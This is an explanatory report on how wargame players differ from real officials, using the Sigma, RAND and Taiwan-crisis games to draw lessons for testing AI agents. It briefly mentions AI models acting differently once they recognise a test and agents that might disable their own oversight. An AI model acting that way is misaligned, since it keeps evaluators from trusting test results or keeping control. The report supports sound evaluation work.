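# Why Wargame Players Behave Differently from Officials, and What This Means for Testing AI Agents

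## How wargames and AI agent tests work, and what they are compared with

A wargame is a model of conflict without real forces, in which the players' decisions change the course of events and those events limit what the players can do next. Armed forces and governments use wargames to test plans, train officers and think through wars they hope never to fight. Players take roles such as a president's adviser, a fleet commander or the leader of an enemy state. Some have held such posts, but many have not. In this report, an *official* is someone who holds or has held the kind of post the game represents, and a *stand-in* is a player without that background.

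Wargame designers have argued for some seventy years about how well players' choices predict the choices officials would make in office. Developers of AI systems now face a similar question. They place an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, in a constructed situation and score what it does. They then have to decide whether to expect the agent to behave the same way when it does real work.

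GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), an audit of Pentagon wargaming for the US Congress, distinguishes wargames from military exercises, which move actual troops and equipment, and from computer modelling, which mostly aims to produce numbers. It also shows how much wargames vary in size. Some involve a few people around a table for a few hours, while a Navy logistics game that the auditors watched in May 2022 had more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations. A game's sponsor is the organisation that commissions it, usually pays for it and uses the result.

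### One turn of a game

In the 1960s the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of Vietnam wargames called Sigma. According to the Hoover Institution, they used none of the maps, dice and miniature tanks that people tend to picture. In the first Sigma game of 1964, a Blue team represented the United States and South Vietnam, a Red team represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a Yellow team represented communist China. By convention, Blue is one's own side and Red is the opponent. The archive entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists about 15 players per team and two moves.

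In an invented example of how a turn in this type of game might run, all the teams read a scenario in which guerrillas have attacked an American air base. Blue debates in its own room and writes an order to bomb two supply depots and warn Hanoi through a neutral government. Red, in another room and unaware of this, orders more troops south. Both orders go to the control cell, also called the white cell, which runs the game and plays everyone whom no team represents. The control cell decides the results: one depot burns, Red's forces capture an American pilot, and the warning arrives late. Each team then receives a report of only what it could plausibly know, and the next turn starts from there. Mouat (2025), in a lecture on wargaming, describes this layout, with separate rooms and an umpire in between, as standard for a "closed" game.

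A debrief, which wargamers call a hot wash, follows the last turn. Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College has estimated that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads, and this data is lost unless someone collects it at once. The Sigma organisers took the debrief seriously, and the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* contains the transcript of a critique by the senior players and extracts from another at working level.

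Control cells decide what follows from each move, which is called adjudication. In rigid adjudication, they apply fixed rules and look up results in tables, often after rolling dice. In free adjudication, which the Sigma game of 1964 used, they rely on their own judgment.

### What games are for, and how they fail

*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) sorts games by purpose. A teaching game helps students or officers grasp an idea such as deterrence. An exploratory game gathers officials, experts and scholars to find out which information or capabilities matter in some situation. Its best product is often a set of further questions. A game that tests a hypothesis needs at least two versions that differ in only one factor. Players must be randomly assigned to versions, and the game must be repeated enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance.

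Goldblum and Reddie's own example of a game that tests a theory is SIGNAL, in which researchers vary the players' arsenals by changing their starting cards. Goldblum, Reddie and their colleagues used it to find some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Most defence games are exploratory, though, and Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often mistake them for tests.

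A game's purpose also matters when people later use the game as evidence about behaviour. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that a designer who wants players to leave with a healthy concern about nuclear escalation may build a very different game from a researcher who wants to measure how cyber attacks affect escalation. If players escalate in a game built to teach that concern, the game's design may have caused the escalation.

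*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) calls a game unhealthy if it fails to meet objectives that it could realistically meet, and calls the reason for the failure a *wargame pathology*. The paper looks for such reasons in each element of a game, from the scenario to the audience.

By this definition, a game can distort behaviour and still be healthy. Players who are bolder than real commanders would ruin a game about whether a crisis stays limited, but their boldness hardly matters if the sponsor wants officers to practise passing orders between headquarters.

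In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) worked from the hypothesis that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that appears valid and leads a decision maker into poor decisions. Their provisional definition of validity required suitable objectives, play according to the design, honest and complete reporting, and acceptance by the sponsor. They called these conditions necessary but insufficient. The conditions do not require players to behave as officials would.

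### What kind of knowledge a game yields

Rubel (2006) tried to fill that gap with theory in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, starts from the practical view that people build simplified mental models of the world, and that a model is valid to the extent that it helps them solve problems.

To rank problems by how much is unknown about them, Rubel then borrows a scale from John Hanley, who wrote a dissertation on wargaming. At one end, nothing is unknown and an engineer can calculate the answer. Further along, the starting conditions are uncertain but their statistics are familiar, as with the likely position of a submarine. The next problems are those where chance affects the results of one's actions, followed by those where an opponent chooses freely. Rubel places war at the far end, structural indeterminacy, where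 people understand important parts of the problem too poorly to state it in any of those ways.

A wargame is a loosely structured tool for loosely structured problems, and Rubel calls the knowledge it produces "indicative". A game can show that an event is possible and suggest what might cause it, but cannot prove that it would happen. Playing the game once gives almost no idea how likely the event is.

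Rubel illustrates this with an instructional board game at the college, in which a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet. Red needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and it rolled five hits in a row, a chance of 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. If the game were played a thousand times, an analyst would recognise the result as a fluke, but most wargames are played only once.

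Counting how often a result recurs across different games does not solve the problem either, because the same result can have different causes. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of one new type sink. One game tests how well the ships can defend themselves. In the other, the umpires sink them on purpose to see how headquarters handles the reports.

How much a wargame's outcome means also depends on how the game is adjudicated. If a game follows good fixed rules, Rubel would treat the result as artificial military history and trace its causes. Under free adjudication, the umpires sometimes start with the situation the sponsor needs for the next move and invent a battle that leads to it. Such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but it is not a sound way to predict who would win.

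Some of what people learn in games is much more reliable because it is a fact about the real world and doesn't depend on the simulation. In one homeland security game, a state agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster and couldn't expect it to arrive automatically. Rubel makes a similar point about games in which staffs sit in separate cells and pass orders over real networks. The command and control in these games is real even though the battle is simulated, so analysts can treat data on it much like experimental data, with due caution if the game ran only once.

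He is less sure of the players' decisions. He uses the term *game artifact* for a defect of the simulation that corrupts cause and effect, and one of his examples is that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. He bases this on his experience as a gamer and supports it with reasons and anecdotes, but no measurements.

### Two kinds of validity

Social scientists would split Rubel's question in two. *Internal validity* is how well a study shows that one factor, and not something else, caused the difference in results. *External validity* is how well a result from a game or test holds in the situation it represents.

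*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers had randomly told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and had varied the training of its crew in the same way. Before the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The researchers then randomly assigned each team a China that either sought escalation or wanted to keep the status quo.

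China's posture changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. Random assignment gives these comparisons internal validity. It cannot show whether a real National Security Council would care as little about a weapon's accuracy, which is a question of external validity.

Advocates of games as a research method base their case on *ecological validity*, the extent to which behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the world. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that wargames have more of it than surveys do, because players are immersed in a scenario, deal with other people and face the consequences of their own choices. Tecott seems right to reply that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still fall well short of real conditions, because players who lose an imaginary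 city are not under the stress of policymakers who might lose a real one.

### The three comparisons

Claims that players behave differently from officials, or much like them, rest on three sorts of comparison.

A game can be compared with a real crisis. The Sigma games seem to do very well on this comparison. According to the Hoover Institution, they correctly predicted when the United States would begin its bombing campaign and land Marines at Da Nang. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that the games repeatedly predicted a costly quagmire, even when the scenario, rules and players changed.

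These matches are in the course of events, and a game can get the course of a war right for reasons that have little to do with whether its players chose as officials would. Some of the players were also making decisions about the actual war at the time, so the matching dates may partly reflect plans they already had. A crisis also differs from any game about it in many ways at once, so when the two diverge, nobody can tell whether the players, the scenario or the absence of real danger caused the difference.

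Wargames are hardest to check against real events when they concern the most important decisions. Crises between nuclear powers have been few, and no two states have ever fought a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in August 1945, when just one country had them. Goldblum and Reddie used wargaming to study low-yield nuclear weapons because there was little or no real data, and Tecott advises scholars to save wargames for such questions. This advice is sensible, but it means researchers rely most on wargames whose results they are least able to check.

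A second approach is to put officials and stand-ins, such as students, through the same game. Everyone faces the same scenario, rules and lack of danger, so a difference in play comes from the players. The comparison cannot reveal distortions that both groups share. If the absence of real consequences makes everybody reckless, officials and students will play alike, and a careless reader will conclude that students are a good substitute for officials in a crisis. "Official" is also a loosely defined category. Lamparth and colleagues drew their experts from academia, the intelligence community, the armed forces and government, and few people in any such sample will have sat on a National Security Council.

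The most direct evidence would come from comparing how the same person behaves in a game and in a real crisis. National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy, Air Force General Curtis LeMay and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, all took part in Sigma games while in office. But there are very few such people, and the crisis they later meet is never quite the one they played. In office they also advise or obey a president who did not play in the game. The game itself may change them, which is often why they were invited. Most professional military games also promise not to attribute players' words to them, as Weuve and colleagues note, because players change their behaviour when they expect an outside audience. This promise makes play franker, but it also makes it harder to match a player with a later decision.

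### An AI agent evaluation in the same terms

The parts of an AI agent evaluation have close counterparts in a wargame. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an imaginary test in which an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. The scenario consists of the customer's complaint and a database of orders. A prompt tells the agent its role and task, as a briefing does for a player. The agent's tools correspond to a player's available moves, and let it check the customer's identity, issue a refund of up to $100 and send a confirmation. In tests of conversational agents, a second model often plays the customer, much as a control cell plays the outside world. Anthropic also runs long conversations with a hostile simulated user to search for misconduct in its own models.

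When the run ends, graders evaluate it. Some are code that checks the outcome. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the code checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Others are *judge models*, AI models that read the transcript and score qualities such as empathy.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, matches these graders to methods of adjudication in wargames. A fixed scoring rule corresponds to rigid adjudication, and an overall judgment by a judge model corresponds to free adjudication. A scoring guide that the judge may adjust within limits falls between the two. The analogy is useful but inexact in one respect, because a wargame umpire decides what happens next and so shapes every later move, whereas a judge model usually scores a run that is already over. In the refund test, the database and the simulated customer determine what happens next.

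Tests are far easier to repeat with AI agents than with people. Anthropic recommends several trials of each task, because an agent with a 75 per cent chance of success on each trial has only about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding in all three of three trials (0.75³). Developers can also change one detail of a scenario and run it again, so they can easily achieve the internal validity that Goldblum and Reddie want from wargames. However, repeating an unrealistic scenario only gives a more precise measurement of how the agent behaves in that scenario, and does not make the scenario more realistic.

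AI developers have one advantage over wargamers on external validity, because they can test the same model they will deploy and compare its behaviour in the test with records of its ordinary use. This is equivalent to comparing the same person in and out of a wargame, on a scale that no study of officials could match. The comparison works for common situations, but for rare and dangerous ones, such as an agent having a real chance to disable its own oversight, developers may have as little to compare with as researchers who study nuclear war. A model that recognises it is being tested may also behave differently in the test.

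### AI as stand-in and AI as the thing tested

Researchers put AI models into wargames for two purposes. One is to have the models stand in for people. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which models play personas such as a data scientist or a lawyer, while another model takes the control role and combines the players' plans into a story of the next month. The other purpose is to learn how the model itself would act, because someone may deploy it as an adviser or an agent.

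A model standing in for a human should be judged differently from a model under test. A stand-in should do what the human would have done, so it fails if it launches missiles where officials would negotiate. A model under test should be compared with its own conduct in deployment. If it launches missiles in the test and would also do so in deployment, the test is accurate, even if the model behaves nothing like a human. The prompts should differ too. An instruction to imitate a general suits a stand-in, but a test of the model that uses this instruction measures how the model portrays generals, unless people will also deploy it with that instruction.

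The study by Lamparth and colleagues combines both purposes. They had three OpenAI models, all now several generations old, simulate teams of experts in the same Taiwan game that their human teams played. The models were used as stand-ins for people: they were given the players' backgrounds and told to reproduce human behaviour accurately. Yet the study warns policymakers to be cautious about granting AI autonomy or following its strategic advice, which concerns how models behave when acting as themselves. The experiment supports that warning only indirectly. It is better evidence of how well those models imitated the 214 experts, but the experts were also playing a game, so a model that matched them exactly would have copied any distortions the game had produced in their behaviour.

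## Officials, experts, students and AI stand-ins in the same role

Between 1958 and 1972, senior American officials and military officers took part in many political-military games, and in some they had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined the declassified records of 26 of these games to find out why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. His study also contains evidence for the common belief that officials play more cautiously than the stand-ins who often replace them.

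The players generally decided against nuclear attack, and Pauly searched the records for their reasons. Players often gave more than one reason in the same game. In twelve games they talked about deterrence, meaning fear of nuclear retaliation. In nine they saw no military need for nuclear weapons, which Pauly calls practicality, and in eight they worried about damage to their reputations. The danger of setting a precedent appears in only one record. Ethical objections were almost as rare. Ludvik (2019) gives the number of games as three in one passage of *Article Review 120* and two in another.

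Pauly compared these officials with undergraduates who had played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s, and the students were much more aggressive. But differences in the scenario or control cell could also have produced the gap. A single game played by both groups would be better evidence.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Pentagon aide John McNaughton said the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He had been involved in those games, which the economist Thomas Schelling had designed for the government only a few months earlier. But his remark is about how the crisis felt, and people may decide differently in a crisis than in a game even if the two feel alike.

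Ludvik, a political scientist who reviewed Pauly's article, considers the contrast with the students one of its two solid findings. He is less satisfied with the scenario descriptions, most of which are only a few words long even in the online appendix. The appendix describes the first game, POLEX I, only as a Polish crisis. If the game involved fighting between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the players' decision not to use nuclear weapons is informative. But the crisis may have resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO forces stayed on their side of the border, and in that case the decision would be unsurprising.

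Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In the game EPSILON 72, the players said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and that nobody could assure them the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence, although the first reason sounds more like practicality. In another game, DETEX, the players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly coded their reason as ambiguous, and Ludvik suggests practicality would fit.

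The coding disputes affect the count of reasons more than the finding that players showed restraint. The thin scenarios are a bigger problem, because players who had no cause to use nuclear weapons reveal little about how cautious officials are. DETEX is more helpful than most games here because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as possible, and the players still saw no good use for them.

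### Elites and the public in the same experiments

Few researchers have put officials and ordinary people through the same wargame, but many have given both groups the same short experiment. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 26 such studies. They compared elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers, with either the general public or a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit).

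In an experiment of this type, researchers change one detail, called the treatment, for a randomly chosen part of each group. The treatment effect is how far this change moves the group's average answer. Kertzer tested whether treatment effects differed between elites and the public, and found a statistically significant difference in 39 of 162 comparisons. Chance alone could produce about eight such differences at the usual 5 per cent threshold. After Kertzer corrected for the number of comparisons, 19 differences remained, or about 12 per cent. These results seem to suggest that researchers can learn how politicians respond by studying voters.

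Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked the analysis in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They excluded 23 treatment effects that they did not consider real tests, such as those the original researchers had expected to be zero, and combined others that were nearly the same. The share of significant differences rose to 23 per cent, but the broad pattern held.

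Most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 had a detectable effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. A treatment that affects neither group makes them look alike, even if they would respond differently to one that worked.

Guntermann and Lenz therefore grouped the treatments by whom they had affected. Elites differed significantly from the public in 43 per cent of cases where a treatment had affected the public, 63 per cent where it had affected elites, and 7 per cent where it had affected neither. On political violence, for example, ordinary people expected voters to reject candidates who supported it, while politicians thought, if anything, that supporting it might help at the polls.

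The 43 and 63 per cent figures probably overstate the gap. They cover only treatments whose measured effect on elites was statistically significant, and some measured effects are large by chance, so this selection favours cases in which elites seem to differ from everyone else. Guntermann and Lenz themselves say that too few treatments worked to support strong conclusions. The higher figures are therefore weak evidence that elites and the public respond differently, just as Kertzer's 12 per cent is weak evidence that they respond alike.

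Officials and students could respond identically to every treatment and still behave very differently on average. Suppose that 20 per cent of officials recommend an air strike when the enemy is passive and 35 per cent do when it escalates, while the figures for students are 50 and 65 per cent. Escalation adds 15 percentage points in both groups, so Kertzer's method, which compares treatment effects, would show no gap, even though the students recommend a strike about twice as often as the officials.

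In this invented case, students would be good players for a game that tests whether enemy escalation makes air strikes more likely, but poor players for one meant to show how likely an air strike is. Pauly and Kertzer could both be right, because Pauly's contrast with the Stanford students is about average aggression, while Kertzer's result is about how players respond to a change.

Guntermann and Lenz came closer to comparing average behaviour when they looked at control groups, which received no treatment. Across these groups, the answers of elites and the public had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Kertzer had found similar correlations in American foreign policy polls from 1975 to 2018, between 0.76 and 0.90 after adjusting for demographic differences. So choices that are popular with elites tend to be popular with the public.

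But a correlation can also miss a constant gap. If students' support for every use of force were 30 points higher than officials', the correlation would still be exactly 1. Guntermann and Lenz point to an experiment by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) in which elites and non-elites made very different decisions about the same foreign policy situation. The experiments in the pool also differ greatly from wargames. One concerned newspaper opinion pieces and another lobbying, and neither required people to argue with colleagues for days about how to run a war.

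### Where expertise matters

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, has watched many different groups play the same games, including a game about cyber attacks and nuclear weapons that had 580 players. In an interview, she said that expertise matters more in technical or tactical games than in games about grand strategy. Many of her undergraduates play strategic games much as experienced practitioners do.

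This seems plausible, because knowing how far a sonar can hear helps a player hunt submarines, but no technical knowledge settles whether an island is worth a war. Schneider has also noticed that Americans of every background tend to open a game by gathering intelligence, trying some covert action, perhaps adding a small cyber operation, and playing for time. She calls this the "throat-clearing move". Some of her foreign groups are more aggressive from the start.

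Regional differences also appeared in games with nuclear weapons. Players from NATO countries generally understood the risks of counterforce attacks, which are strikes on an enemy's own nuclear weapons. When Schneider's team ran the same game in South America, which has no nuclear powers, military officers were more likely to launch such attacks and to launch them early. She suggests this is because they have not had the fifty years of discussion about nuclear stability that NATO officers have had.

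These are a practitioner's observations, and she gave no figures for them in the interview. Her project on AI and crises was still examining whether players' jobs and training affected their choices. The South American example also fits awkwardly with her general rule, because whether to attack another country's nuclear forces is a strategic decision, yet experience seems to have mattered a great deal. Perhaps players' choices depend on whether they have absorbed a particular set of ideas, not on how senior they are. If so, "official" is too broad a category for choosing players. A serving officer from a country without nuclear weapons might be a worse stand-in for an American general than a student who has just taken a course on deterrence.

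Schneider's view of undergraduates doesn't necessarily contradict Pauly's. Her clearest example is the opening move, when a player gives up almost nothing by being cautious. The decision to use nuclear weapons usually comes later, when a side is losing or has run out of other options. Two groups that make similar opening moves may make different choices at that point.

### The same officials in a game and in office

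Several officials who took part in the 1964 Sigma games on Vietnam helped decide the real policy within months of playing. This allows a rough comparison of how they behaved in a game and in office.

Ford, then a CIA officer, was present at Sigma I-64, the first game of 1964, and describes it in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The game ran from 6 to 9 April, and its main question was whether air strikes on North Vietnam could keep South Vietnam from collapsing. The players ranged from lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, and the Blue team included some firm believers in air power. In the game, North Vietnam kept up the war in the South despite heavy bombing. Blue could then either widen the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility.

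Senior officials came to criticise the game on its last day, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, angrily said that someone had rigged it. The Pentagon ran a second version, Sigma II, in September. This time the principals themselves played, and the outcome was just as depressing. Schneider describes both games as escalating in small steps, with each side answering the other's last move with a slightly harsher one. These "nibbling strategies", as they are termed in the second game's records, did little to weaken the Viet Cong.

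That November, a government working group gave President Johnson's advisers three options, which *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013) describes from the official files. The United States could continue as before, bomb North Vietnam hard and without interruption (which the planners called a fast or full squeeze), or increase the pressure gradually while holding talks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the fast squeeze, but almost all of the president's staff opposed it. The government chose the gradual option and began sustained attacks in early 1965. Ford notes that the real air campaign and its outcome somewhat resembled the Blue team's course of action and its outcome in the first game.

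Players in the Sigma games behaved fairly similarly to officials. Blue escalated step by step in the game, and the government then did the same in Vietnam. Historians usually ask why officials ignored such a clear warning. The games didn't change anyone's mind about the policy, but that doesn't make them unrealistic.

Existing plans may explain the match, as they may explain the dates the games predicted. In March 1964, three weeks before Sigma I-64, the president directed the armed forces to prepare for "graduated overt military pressure" on North Vietnam.

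The comparison is also less clear for individuals than for teams, because the officials drew different lessons from the games. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games made CIA director John McCone and under secretary of state George Ball less confident in bombing. Ball cited one of the games when he asked the secretary of state why the government was still considering air strikes. LeMay, McGeorge Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara attacked the games as useless or biased. LeMay continued to argue for a quick and heavy campaign, so he never supported the gradual approach that had failed in the game. Bundy better fits the usual story that officials watched gradual escalation fail and then backed it in office. In mid-1964 he advised the president that a first strike should kill as few people as possible.

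The officials also faced pressures in office that they had not faced in any game. Ford points out that 1964 was an election year, that Johnson did not want to appear weak against communism, and that the policymakers cared more about America's position in the world than about Vietnam itself. A player can accept that bombing has failed and go home, but Johnson's advisers had to recommend something. At one of the November meetings, everyone agreed that losing South Vietnam would be a catastrophe.

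Johnson had not played, and he may never have heard the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara. Pauly told the Harvard Political Review that Johnson relied on informal Tuesday lunches instead of the formal channels through which the Joint Chiefs reported. According to Poole and Andrade, none of the Chiefs regularly attended these lunches until late 1967.

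### AI models as stand-ins for people

Replacing human players with AI models raises the same question more sharply. Lamparth and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because their human experts and simulated teams faced the same decisions in the same Taiwan crisis. The version of the study presented at a conference in 2024 has 107 experts, in 21 teams, and two AI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in releases from 2023. The later version has 214 experts and adds a third model, GPT-4o, in a release from 2024.

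For each simulated game, a single model received descriptions of six players and wrote out their discussion before choosing the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each setup, then compared how often the experts and the simulated teams chose each of 21 possible actions. They also checked whether teams that were aggressive in the first move stayed aggressive in the second.

| Players | Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from the experts | Chance of aggression in move two after aggression in move one | Chance of aggression in move two after de-escalation in move one |
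|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, seems to imitate the experts best by the first measure, but that measure treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 was also the most willing of the three to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon fire automatically. A stand-in that matches the experts on 16 of the 21 actions can still ruin a game if one of the other five starts a war. The counts aren't very stable either. In the conference version, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8.

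All three models were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless the Chinese fired first, so they were not simply more warlike than people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon, but only to find targets. In the second move, the models' differences from the experts followed no clear pattern.

The models reached their decisions in a much less human way. The simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion did not help. More simulated discussion made the teams more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than they were. It also made all three models choose more actions than the human teams did.

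Changing the simulated players' ages, genders and professions also made no significant difference to any of the models' actions. Even teams made up entirely of "strict pacifists" played like teams of "aggressive sociopaths". This makes the models useless for studying whether officials play differently from students, because if describing a player as a sociopath has no effect, describing one as a former ambassador is unlikely to have one. Newer models may do better, but anyone who wants to use them as stand-ins should repeat this check first.

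*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a more recent crisis game in which an AI model played the Russian government against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The National Security Institute at George Mason University ran the game in November 2025. Wolfe calls the model "off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0", which does not identify an exact version, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, so the model was probably well behind the best available.

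In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The institute prompted the model to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of its main institutions, giving the most weight to the Putin regime. The prompt also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the United Nations and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged video footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and ordered deniable underwater operations.

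The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged the performance. They found the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action realistic, and it split the NATO players over how firmly to respond. But they thought this Russia was too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, never reacted out of proportion, and showed none of the brinkmanship that the specialists expected from the Kremlin. Its ministries worked together without delays or corruption. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering better terms on liquefied natural gas to Poland, which does not import any from Russia.

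Wolfe offers two explanations for the model's restraint: the escalation penalty rewarded caution, and models trained on large collections of text tend to produce measured, consensus answers. The institute did not run the game again without the penalty, so it cannot separate the two explanations. If the penalty was the main cause, Russia's restraint was an escalation artifact, meaning escalation or restraint that comes from a game's design rather than from the player.

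No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so the game cannot show whether the model was worse than the usual alternative, a group of Western analysts in that role. Expert judgement is also an imperfect measure, because specialists who think the Kremlin is volatile will mark down a calm performance even when the real Kremlin would have stayed calm.

### When the model itself is the player

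Developers can test the same model they will deploy, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, tools and permissions. If any of these differ in deployment, the developer has in effect tested a stand-in for the deployed agent.

The version of the model matters because even closely related models can behave differently. The three OpenAI models tended to choose different actions in the same Taiwan crisis. A government that tested one and deployed another would have results for the wrong model. The same problem arises if a developer updates a model after testing it.

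Small changes to the prompt can matter just as much. The briefing in the Taiwan game listed the president's three priorities, of which the first was to protect American lives and the last was to avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues removed this list in some runs. With the list included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to hold fire until the Chinese fired first. This is odd given the instruction to avoid escalation, although protecting American lives came first on the list. If the prompt used in practice included the list, a test without it would have understated how aggressively these models act.

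Tools and permissions determine how far an agent can act on its preferences. Good conduct under the $100 limit in Anthropic's refund example is weak evidence of what the agent would do if a company later removed the limit or gave it access to the whole customer database. A test may also give an agent powers it will never have in practice, and so reveal misconduct that could not occur outside the test.

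Many AI systems will advise people instead of acting alone. An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames should give AI systems the role they will have in real decisions, so that designers can see how the whole process performs under stress. Testing a model that will advise a group of officers therefore requires someone to play the officers. Students in that role may trust or question the model's advice differently from people who have held command.

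## How a game's design produces escalation or restraint among human players

The outcome of a wargame depends partly on who plays it, but the scenario, the rules and the control cell can also push players towards war or away from it. In the mid-1950s, two departments of the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, each built a game about US-Soviet rivalry and called it the Cold War Game. Players started nuclear wars more than once in the mathematicians' version, but nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' version.

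### The two Cold War games at RAND

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from RAND's archives. The mathematicians' game came first. Its designers hoped to test real strategies with it, so they wanted fixed rules and quantities that players could manipulate. Experts could use their judgement while setting up the model, but not during play. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, compared a human player to an analogue computer that receives stimuli and produces decisions.

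Play lasted two weeks, and the players together managed 19 countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They traded, formed alliances, acquired foreign bases, used underground organisations to cause strikes, and fought conventional or atomic wars. They could see much of one another's boards, so they had few secrets. In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union attacked with hydrogen bombs almost at once. A third player, who ran an invented Middle East, then occupied both. The final round began in the present, covered about two years and ended in atomic war.

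RAND's social scientists thought this game was ridiculous, and they played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds lasted a few days and helped them work out the format. In the third, a dozen staff members spent about half their time on the game for four weeks. In the fourth, 13 people, including three senior diplomats from the State Department, worked on it almost full time for a month.

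Teams in this game played the leaders of real governments. They sent written moves to referees, who could reject any move that a government would not be free to make. A group called "Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of important people. The referees could also leak a secret move, or a false version of it, to the other side. Much of the play resembled ordinary diplomacy. In one round, the Soviet team modernised its forces but avoided dramatic aggression, and the NATO countries began to doubt their whole plan for a war in Europe. The instability of the French government frustrated the American team, as it did in real life.

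Emery attributes the different outcomes to how responsible players felt for their moves. He argues that the realistic game engaged their emotions and made them imagine what their moves would do to people, so they held back even though they never made an explicit moral argument. The mathematicians' game reduced a hydrogen bomb to a set of percentages, which made it easy to treat using one as an ordinary move.

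His best evidence comes from W. P. Davison, a RAND researcher who wrote in 1958 that players felt a "sense of crushing responsibility". Davison noticed that people who had called for bold policies in lectures or publications usually became as cautious during the game as the leaders they had criticised. Davison's observation is valuable because it compares the same people inside and outside the game. But he later ran a similar game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so he was not a neutral observer.

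The rules could also explain the difference. In a damage table that survives from the mathematicians' game, the target of a hydrogen bomb attack lost 50 per cent of its capital and 30 per cent of its population if nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year, or the target the year before. Otherwise, the losses were 30 and 15 per cent. A third entry, for "all cases", gives higher losses, and Emery found no further discussion of how the table worked. But on the first two entries, a country that struck first did far more damage than one that struck back, so even an unemotional player who only wanted to come out ahead had a good reason to attack early. This suggests that, contrary to Emery's argument, players who cared only about deterrence and self-interest would not necessarily have shown restraint in both games.

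The mathematicians' game also had only one political scientist among its players, while the social scientists' game had many regional specialists and, in the last round, diplomats. The social scientists told most teams to act as they thought their governments really would, so some of the restraint may have come from players predicting what Moscow or Paris would do rather than from a feeling of responsibility. These instructions cannot explain all of the restraint, because the American team was free to choose whatever strategy it thought best and also held back.

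The social scientists also played only four rounds, two of them trials. Even if the true chance of nuclear use were 20 per cent per round, all four rounds would pass without it about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). A Soviet team that avoids aggressive moves gives its opponents little reason to consider nuclear weapons.

Emery is not certain why the mathematicians' players went nuclear. Besides abstraction, he suggests that the players may not have taken the game seriously or may have been testing its limits. RAND recorded the whole two-week game in 1954, but Emery found that RAND no longer had a machine that could play the recordings.

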